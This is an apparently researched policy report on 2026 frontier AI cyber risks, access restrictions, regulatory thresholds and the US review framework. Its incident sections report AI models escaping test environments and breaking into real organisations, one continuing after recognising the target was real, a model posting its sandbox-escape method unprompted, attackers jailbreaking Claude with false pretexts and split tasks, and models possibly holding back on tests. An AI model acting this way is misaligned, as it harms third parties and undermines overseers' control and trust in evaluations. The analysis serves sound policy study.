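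Other results suggest that older models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before. Mozilla, by contrast, rated the model as good as elite human researchers, but saw no new classes of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. These advantages help maintainers with limited time, but they make a weaker case for treating the model as unique. The Commerce Department's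 June order against Anthropic's later models raises the same question, since Anthropic says that other public models could find the flaws behind the order.

### Attacks on real systems

The Chinese state-sponsored campaign that RUSI discusses is much closer to evidence of harm. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Anthropic estimates that its Claude model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

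The operators got past Claude's safeguards by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and by splitting the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified affected organisations over the following ten days.

The campaign shows that a model took part in real break-ins, which no benchmark can show, but not how many of them the group would have managed without AI. The group was well resourced and relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools. The model also slowed the operators down with mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The case doesn't straightforwardly support restricting the most capable models either, because the group used a commercial model months before Mythos Preview existed, and a threshold set at the level of Mythos would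 probably not have covered it.

In 2026 AI models broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were involved and were trying to complete a test of their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) links the incident to the removal of safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

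Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

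The three Claude models involved behaved differently. One continued its attack even after acknowledging in its written reasoning that the target was real. Another considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest stopped once it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic takes some comfort from this, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

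These incidents caused real harm without any malicious customer being involved. They were also partly failures of containment. Anthropic's models used only basic techniques, and six of 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. The OpenAI case is more worrying as evidence of ability, because its models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape containment.

Advocates quickly used the incidents to argue for legislation. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, calls them "warning shots" and says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. But a list of approved customers would not have prevented any of these break-ins, because the developers or their contractors were testing the models when they happened. The incidents are better evidence for rules on how companies test and contain models, or for limits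 on training. They were also not part of the public case for Trump's June order, because both companies disclosed them in July.

A rise in recorded flaws, such as the one Epoch AI found, is weaker evidence of harm than any of these cases. Attackers never exploit most recorded flaws, so more discoveries don't necessarily lead to more attacks.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers biological risks as well as hacking. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards. Most of these tools are specialised for work such as designing proteins, so a rule aimed at general-purpose frontier models could miss many of them.

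General-purpose models raise a different concern, that they could give a non-expert some of the knowledge a weapons programme needs. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude from examples that existing models can already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. But good guidance may not be enough, because attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues treat material barriers as a reason for uncertainty about how much AI increases the danger.

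Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for reasons other than biological risk. In its system card, the company judged the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Trump's order likewise provides for a classified test of cyber abilities only.

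Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues found that current systems are not capable of this. Their report came out in February, before Mythos Preview and the disclosures in July, but those incidents do not overturn its finding.

Escaping from a test environment is one of the abilities an out-of-control system would need, but both companies could still switch their models off.

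In the system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what the company intended, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It reasoned that people give a more capable model harder tasks and supervise it less, so its rare failures can do more damage. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox and send a message to a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

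Anthropic also asked whether the model could speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Technical staff reported that it made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach the threshold, but it was less confident than it had been for any previous model. Some of the supporting evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion.

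Qiao and colleagues, a mainly Chinese group, similarly find that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already cause harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. They still want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences might be irreversible. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so a government that cites their report to support a licence or a ban is adding its own judgement about how much risk to accept.

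### Whether restricting access helps

None of the tests of Mythos Preview compared attacks with and without restrictions on the model. The argument for holding it back is mostly about timing. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could benefit first if companies release models carelessly. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. People also feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The comparison is reasonable, but governments can't use it to work out how long a head start defenders need.

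The rise in published flaws that Epoch AI found is some evidence that Anthropic's partners used their head start. It shows a benefit from giving defenders the model and the money to use it, but it doesn't show that withholding the model from everyone else helped. Finding flaws also protects people only once someone fixes them.

GPT-5.5 is a rough comparison. OpenAI released it without the cyber catastrophe that some people feared, and in the British tests it finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. But Epoch AI found that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was much better at writing exploits. The absence of a catastrophe within a few weeks also doesn't rule out smaller harms. Epoch AI forecasts, plausibly given the test results, that if such abilities became widely available, developers would have to patch software much faster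 to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

Jungco (2026) reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that, days after the limited release of Mythos, Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached the model through a contractor's systems. The claim suggests that restricting a model to a short list of users can fail if outsiders get access through suppliers, though it is not evidence that the group attacked anyone.

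Advocates of government control also argue that a company might not choose to restrict its next model. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reached the company's "high" rating for cyber risk, and ARI cites an allegation that OpenAI released it without some of the safeguards that critics thought the rating required. If restrictions work, these examples are a good reason not to rely on voluntary restraint, but they aren't evidence that restrictions work.

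Restricting a model also hurts defenders who can't get access to it. Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to respond to the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Axios that safety required "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The company has an interest in saying this because it depends on openly shared models, but it had also just suffered the kind of attack that access controls are supposed to prevent.

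## How a government decides which models are covered

Governments have used or proposed three kinds of threshold to decide whether a rule applies to a model. The European Union and President Biden based theirs on the computing power used in training, President Trump ordered a test of what models can do, and China has proposed looking at a model's size and its rank among the world's models.

Whether a government uses a compute threshold or a test of ability to decide which models are covered affects which powers it can use. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before starting it, so a compute threshold could support a rule against starting. A test of ability comes too late for that, but is a better basis for deciding who may use a model.

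### Counting the compute

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) sets out the main legal thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) poses "systemic risk", and gives its maker extra duties. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and also covered data centres able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A data centre with that capacity would need about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at its theoretical top speed, and longer in practice.

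Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, in effect, the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

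Caputo reports that leading models in early 2025 were trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on that much text takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is well above the EU threshold but about a third of Biden's.

The formula covers only pre-training. Developers now spend much more than they used to on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training algorithm rewards good results. The AI Act counts the "cumulative compute" used for training, which can include this stage. Caputo doubts that the phrase covers what makes reasoning models capable, since part of their ability comes from the extra computing they do when they answer a question.

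The EU threshold is only a presumption. The European Commission can also classify a model by its own decision or because evaluations show "high-impact capabilities", and it has to keep the criteria up to date. Caputo still expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because regulators have limited staff and a number gives them a definite cutoff.

Compute appeals to lawmakers partly because, as *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes, it is measurable, known before training and tied to expensive hardware. It also used to predict a model's ability fairly well. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the compute and data used in pre-training and the resulting performance. A regulator could therefore estimate from the inputs how big an advance to expect, and leave small companies alone.

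### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, such as better training methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the ability that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example would take 6 × 10²⁴ a year later, below both the EU threshold and Biden's. In about 15 months, a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the EU threshold.

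The same drift means that a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. After two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, a developer who stays just under 10²⁵ FLOP can train a model that would have required roughly 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The sixfold figure is an average, and the gain may vary by ability, but even a much slower rate would make a threshold obsolete within a few years.

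Anthropic's figures suggest that this has already happened to the American threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on social media, according to a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that McCandlish confirmed the figures include reinforcement learning.

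A commenter replying to backslashN points out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If they did, Biden's threshold would still have covered the models that worried officials most in 2026. But it would have missed others that were at the frontier when they came out, and a rule about frontier models should not depend on how efficiently a company trains them.

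Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Regulators therefore cannot rely on outside estimates to determine which models are above a compute threshold. They need developers to report their training compute, and they need some way to check those reports.

Lowering the threshold would cover efficient models again, but it would also cover older, weaker ones that used a lot of compute because their developers trained them badly. De Mooy adds that companies can arrange their training to stay under a threshold. They can also change what a finished model can do through fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, without using enough compute to cross the threshold.

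One alternative is to measure the result of pre-training instead of the compute used. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. More efficient training lowers the loss even if compute stays the same, so a limit based on loss avoids much of the drift. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with identical loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability.

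Caputo's paper, written when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, considered what would happen if pre-training stopped producing gains. Pre-training still works, since Kaplan's and Pachocki's figures show that loss has kept falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Caputo's conclusion for regulators still holds, because compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability.

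### Ability that comes from outside the model

Even a perfect measure of training would miss abilities that people add to a model afterward. Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these "non-model gains" and describe three kinds.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or generating many answers and combining them. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model with only four billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by using a technique called recursive self-aggregation. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A threshold based on training would not capture either improvement. This complicates access controls, which assume that the restricted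 model remains more capable than the ones anybody can download.

Systems gain comes from what developers build around the model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, the tools a human researcher would use, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day. A company can build such a system for far less than it costs to train a frontier model, and anyone can copy the design once it is public.

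Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws or classified data on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. They admit that the size of the effect is very hard to estimate when the assets are secret. Asset gain matters to fewer people because few organisations hold such assets, and most of those are governments.

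Goemans and colleagues want to add to rules on models, not replace them. They accept much of the objection that a weak model stays weak whatever tools it has, so the model is still the right thing to regulate. Big Sleep and similar systems, for example, mostly used models at or near the frontier. But Goemans and colleagues argue that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level with them, even if the best results still need the best model. That seems right, and it means that a threshold based on the model alone will be too generous by an amount nobody knows in advance.

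### Size and rank

China's commerce and science ministries published a draft on 16 October 2026 that would add 23 AI technologies to the government's list of banned or restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, and leaves the technical criteria to an annex. The magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that a large model's core technology would be covered if the model used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the top ten in the world in ability. The business news site 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives the two-trillion figure.

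The size and ranking conditions cover different models. According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is below the size threshold, but it ranks in the top ten. It would still be exempt because its weights are published. ERNIE 5.0 would not qualify for that exemption because Baidu has kept it closed.

Parameter count is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of ability. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the parameters process any given token, and the compute formula counts only that fraction. A model could have two trillion parameters, use 50 billion of them per token, and need only 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. The table applies the thresholds to this model and three others, all invented.

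| Example model | Training compute | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above Biden's 10²⁶? | Meets China's draft compute or size condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
| A model of equal ability and no greater size, one year later | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion used per token, 15 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes, by size |
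| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes, by compute |

Any of the four could still be covered in China if it ranked in the top ten. A threshold based on rank rises as models improve, so officials don't have to guess how efficient training will become. It also fits the usual definition of a frontier model, which compares a model with the best ones available at the time.

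A model's rank doesn't measure how dangerous it is. If twenty models can write working exploits, a top-ten rule leaves out half of them, and if none can, it still covers ten. A company also can't know before release where its model will rank, because that depends partly on what competitors publish. A few months later, the same model might drop out of the top ten while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

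Which models are covered also depends on how they are ranked. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models that took different tests can be compared. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. Models whose ranges overlap could change places if the set of tests were slightly different, and that would be a poor reason to require an export licence from one company but not another. Epoch AI also found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, so a ranking can go out of date quickly.

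The Chinese government has at least said it will revise the list. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster, a commerce ministry spokesperson said officials would remove technology that was no longer advanced. That would take models that have become ordinary off the list, but would not help officials catch a small, efficient model outside the top ten.

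The draft also contains something close to a public ability threshold for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. 荣 reports that an agent's technology could be covered if the agent can break a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. It could also be covered if the agent can choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time. Developers can plan around these numbers, but the numbers mean little without an agreed set of tasks, because almost any agent will score 90% if the steps are easy enough.

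### How an ability test works

Under President Trump's order in the Federal Register, a model that reaches the threshold in the classified cyber test becomes a "covered frontier model". Before deciding, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) must consult the national cyber director, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and other officials. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify.

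The officials' tasks and passing score are secret, but public tests such as the British network simulations show roughly how such a process works. To turn such a test into a threshold, officials also have to decide beforehand what success rate counts as dangerous. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more demanding version for biological weapons. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know, because a model may answer difficult questions without making an attacker more likely to succeed.

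The main advantage of capability tests over compute thresholds is that they apply regardless of how the developer achieved the ability. Two models that hack equally well get the same treatment, even if one took far more compute to train. A test can also include some gains that come from outside the model, if testers give it good tools and plenty of time.

Small samples make the result uncertain. Suppose officials set the threshold at a 50% success rate and a model succeeds in six of ten attempts. A 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so officials cannot tell whether the model is above or below the threshold. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. Running a long simulated attack a hundred times is expensive, especially if officials have to finish before a planned release.

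### What a test can miss

Testers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show its full ability. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts of agents' benchmark performance for low and high elicitation, because better prompts, tools and surrounding software raise a model's scores. A government that tests a model with a simple setup could therefore wrongly conclude that it is below the threshold, and an outsider with a better setup could show the error a month later.

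Goemans and colleagues think testers cannot find a model's absolute limit and should instead estimate what an attacker with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. An agency could use one budget to represent a criminal gang and a much larger one to represent a foreign intelligence service. This approach more accurately reflects what a test can show, but somebody still has to decide which attacker the threshold is for.

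Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, has argued in a call for proposals that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role they are expected to play. Policies that take effect when a model reaches a certain ability only work if someone can measure that ability accurately. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities stay below some upper limit. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, testers can no longer use it to set that limit and can only say that the model is at least this good. Britain's AI Security Institute had reached this point with its own cyber tasks by spring 2026. The post suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved yet, though these show what a model can do in mathematics more readily than whether it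 can take over a hospital's network.

Models may also notice that they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues warned. A model that notices might still try just as hard, but if it held back, its score would make it look safer than it was.

A model's beliefs about the test setting affect how testers should interpret its failures much more than its successes. If it writes a working exploit, it has the ability, whatever it believed about the setting. If it fails, it may lack the ability, may have refused because of its safeguards, or may have held back on purpose. Testers can rule out some of these explanations by using a version without safeguards, or by training the model further on similar tasks to see whether its score rises sharply. They can also make the test more realistic, but this increases the danger if the model escapes the test environment, as the accidents in Anthropic's evaluations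 showed.

Test results also go out of date, as the update to Mythos Preview showed. Goemans and colleagues recommend retesting models after release whenever somebody finds a better way to use them, and watching public leaderboards for signs that this has happened. They expect the problem to grow if developers learn to build models that keep learning in use, because a model would then gradually change after passing a test.

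### Secret tests and public screens

The government has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. If developers knew the tasks, they could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become much less informative. Publishing a test of hacking ability might also show attackers which methods the government fears.

But developers can't plan around a secret threshold. A company may spend months training a model and promise it to customers before learning that it is covered. The order's offer to assess models under development reduces this problem, but only for companies that approach the government first. Outsiders are worse off, because they can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to companies they like and dislike. When De Mooy wrote in August 2026, the White House had said it would keep the whole framework secret, including its procedures.

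De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but wants the government to publish which kinds of capability lead to designation, what standard of evidence applies, and how the NSA director decides. Export law offers a precedent. For decades the American government published the encryption key length or computer speed at which a product came under control but kept its assessment methods secret, so companies could work out their obligations without learning what the government knew about breaking codes.

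De Mooy proposes a public screen for AI models, based on compute or ability, followed by a classified test. A company whose model meets the screen's criteria would know that the government wants to test it, and the test would determine whether restrictions apply. This division makes sense because inclusion leads to a test rather than a ban, so the screen can include some harmless models. Officials can therefore set its threshold lower than they would set one for restrictions.

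A compute screen would still miss efficient models unless officials kept lowering it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a screen that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two. By then it would cover many small companies and university laboratories. Toh and Jain avoid some of this by treating compute only as a floor, which can move a model into a stricter category but never out of one. Tests for dangerous abilities decide the boundary at the frontier, and a model goes into the strictest category that any of their measures indicates. They would have an independent evaluation body certify the result, because nobody checks developers who classify their own models and legislators are slow.

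Someone would still have to identify the low-compute models that need testing. De Mooy proposes adding other triggers, including major changes after training, publication of the weights, the number of people a model reaches, and reports of incidents. The last two work only after release, which is too late for a model whose weights are public. A score on a public benchmark would give better early warning if developers had to run the benchmark before release and report the result honestly.

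De Mooy would also extend designation from models to the systems built with them, such as groups of agents that share tools and data, and hold whoever assembles a system responsible for it. This would cover capabilities that a test of the model misses because they come from the system. It would also cover a very large number of businesses, most of which, as Goemans and colleagues point out, add nothing to what the underlying model can already do. Officials would have to find the few businesses that do add capabilities, and those businesses may not know that they have done so.

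## US government review before release and the choice of first users

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary procedure covering any model that crosses a classified cyber threshold. Officials can examine the model first and help choose who gets it next, but the company can still legally release it. The order gave officials until 1 August to work out the details.

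### The procedure in section 3

Trump assigned the work jointly to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). The Commerce Department got only a consulting role, although it already had agreements to test developers' models. It had signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

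Once the NSA director has used the classified benchmark to designate a model as covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's confidential information and guard against insider theft. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Trump said the choice should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but he set no criteria for partners, no limit on their number and no way to settle disagreements over them.

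In the Federal Register text, the 30 days of government access end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports usually describe them as a review before public release. The partner stage has no time limit, so a covered model could spend a month with the government and several more weeks with partners before the public could use it. The 30-day period is still a real concession to developers, since a draft of the order in May reportedly allowed 90 days of government access.

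Officials had also considered making review mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration considers mandatory pre-release vetting of AI models* described those plans before the order came out, when a White House official was still dismissing talk of an order as "speculation". In the final order, Trump ruled out a mandatory licence, but that clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already had under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue under it if officials treated the framework as compulsory.

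Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing or new statute to authorise it, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. This is probably right about a general licensing system, but an agency that already has a suitable power can keep a single model from its users without such a system. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

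The Congressional Research Service points out practical weaknesses in the review. It could miss models whose developers decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The government may ask participating companies probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and collecting these details could attract hackers. The order also provided no new funding.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose early users

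Before the summer of 2026, the companies decided who got their models first. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the members of a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Glasswing began in April with a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and then took in about 40 more organisations. Members used the model to find and patch flaws in their own software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so giving a few organisations access can protect many people outside them.

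OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. CNBC reported in July that both companies had often included major business customers in their early releases (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A company that picks the first users has a commercial reason to favour its best customers, and it doesn't have to explain its choice to a small hospital it leaves out. Favouritism was therefore possible before the government became involved in the choice.

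*US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the White House objected to one of these choices well before the order, when Anthropic planned to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The doubt about computing power reflected the government's interest as a customer, which is hard to separate from its role in judging who else should have the model. Glasswing still grew, and by June it had 150 member organisations in more than 15 countries.

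### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

The government had more success when it asked OpenAI to limit its next model release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees about a limited rollout and called it "not our preferred long term model". The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, about 20 organisations according to the newsletter SmarterX. In his public announcement, Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch, so the government's request changed what OpenAI did.

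It is less clear how far officials chose the users. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol. Sending officials a list of partners is different from asking their permission, but the difference is small if OpenAI would drop any partner they objected to.

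OpenAI was also following an unfinished procedure. At a briefing on 26 June, its executives told reporters that the voluntary framework in Trump's order did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. On the same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to its Mythos 5 model for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. For a short time, the strongest new models from both companies were available only to organisations that the government accepted.

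OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step and objected to making it the default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The preview gave the partners some time to look for flaws in their own systems but little time to fix them.

### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

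In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump had ordered (section 2). AI models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several organisations may scan the same software and send its developers overlapping reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check which flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first. The Treasury leads it, with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

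Section 2 does not give the clearinghouse any role in deciding who may use a model. But on 17 July CNBC reported, citing one anonymous person, that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could get new models. CNBC cited two people for the broader claim that the administration was already dictating access, and one for the prediction that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner.

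A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* nevertheless concluded that the government had gained control over the distribution of frontier AI without legislation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few sources, especially as part of their account was about the future. But the denial is also hard to accept in full, because OpenAI had changed both the timing and scope of its launch three weeks earlier at the government's request.

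The clearinghouse might have a say in access for an innocent reason. Officials who coordinate the patching of hospital or bank software would want the organisations that maintain it to have the best tools early, and would want to know who has the model so that they know whom to expect reports from. However, public information does not establish whether Gold Eagle became a body that only advises on who would make good use of a model or one that can exclude everyone else.

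### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. It may still not have been final. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that attendees discussed holding another event about the proposal.

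The White House decided to show the framework's text only to participating companies. Trump's order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Asked about this, the official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from leaks and from the order, which lists what the framework must cover. It is supposed to set rules for how the government handles a model during the 30 days, including who may see it, how officials protect it from theft and what they may do with the company's intellectual property. It is also supposed to cover trusted partners, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would qualify or whether any foreign government could. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White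 House’s AI Whitelist* likewise described confusion about the trusted-partner programme, although it added that membership "may be one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

The treatment of open-weight models is the best-documented part of the framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said that the vetting would not apply to these models at all. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* gives a slightly different account, in which companies can submit closed models for review and, under one clause, nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. Under Axios' version, officials could still ask to see an open model before its developer publishes the weights. If the three people are right, the framework exempts the models for which a check before release matters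 most, since nobody can recall published weights.

A practical reason for the exemption is that the framework depends on developers who want to stay on good terms with the US government, and many of the best open models come from Chinese companies that have no such reason to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. But American developers also publish model weights, and the government could have asked them to take part.

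It is also unclear who runs the process. In August, 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the White House had put no single official or department in charge. It said the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was leading the work with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A company with a complaint about its review might therefore not know where to take it.

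The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Releases since September

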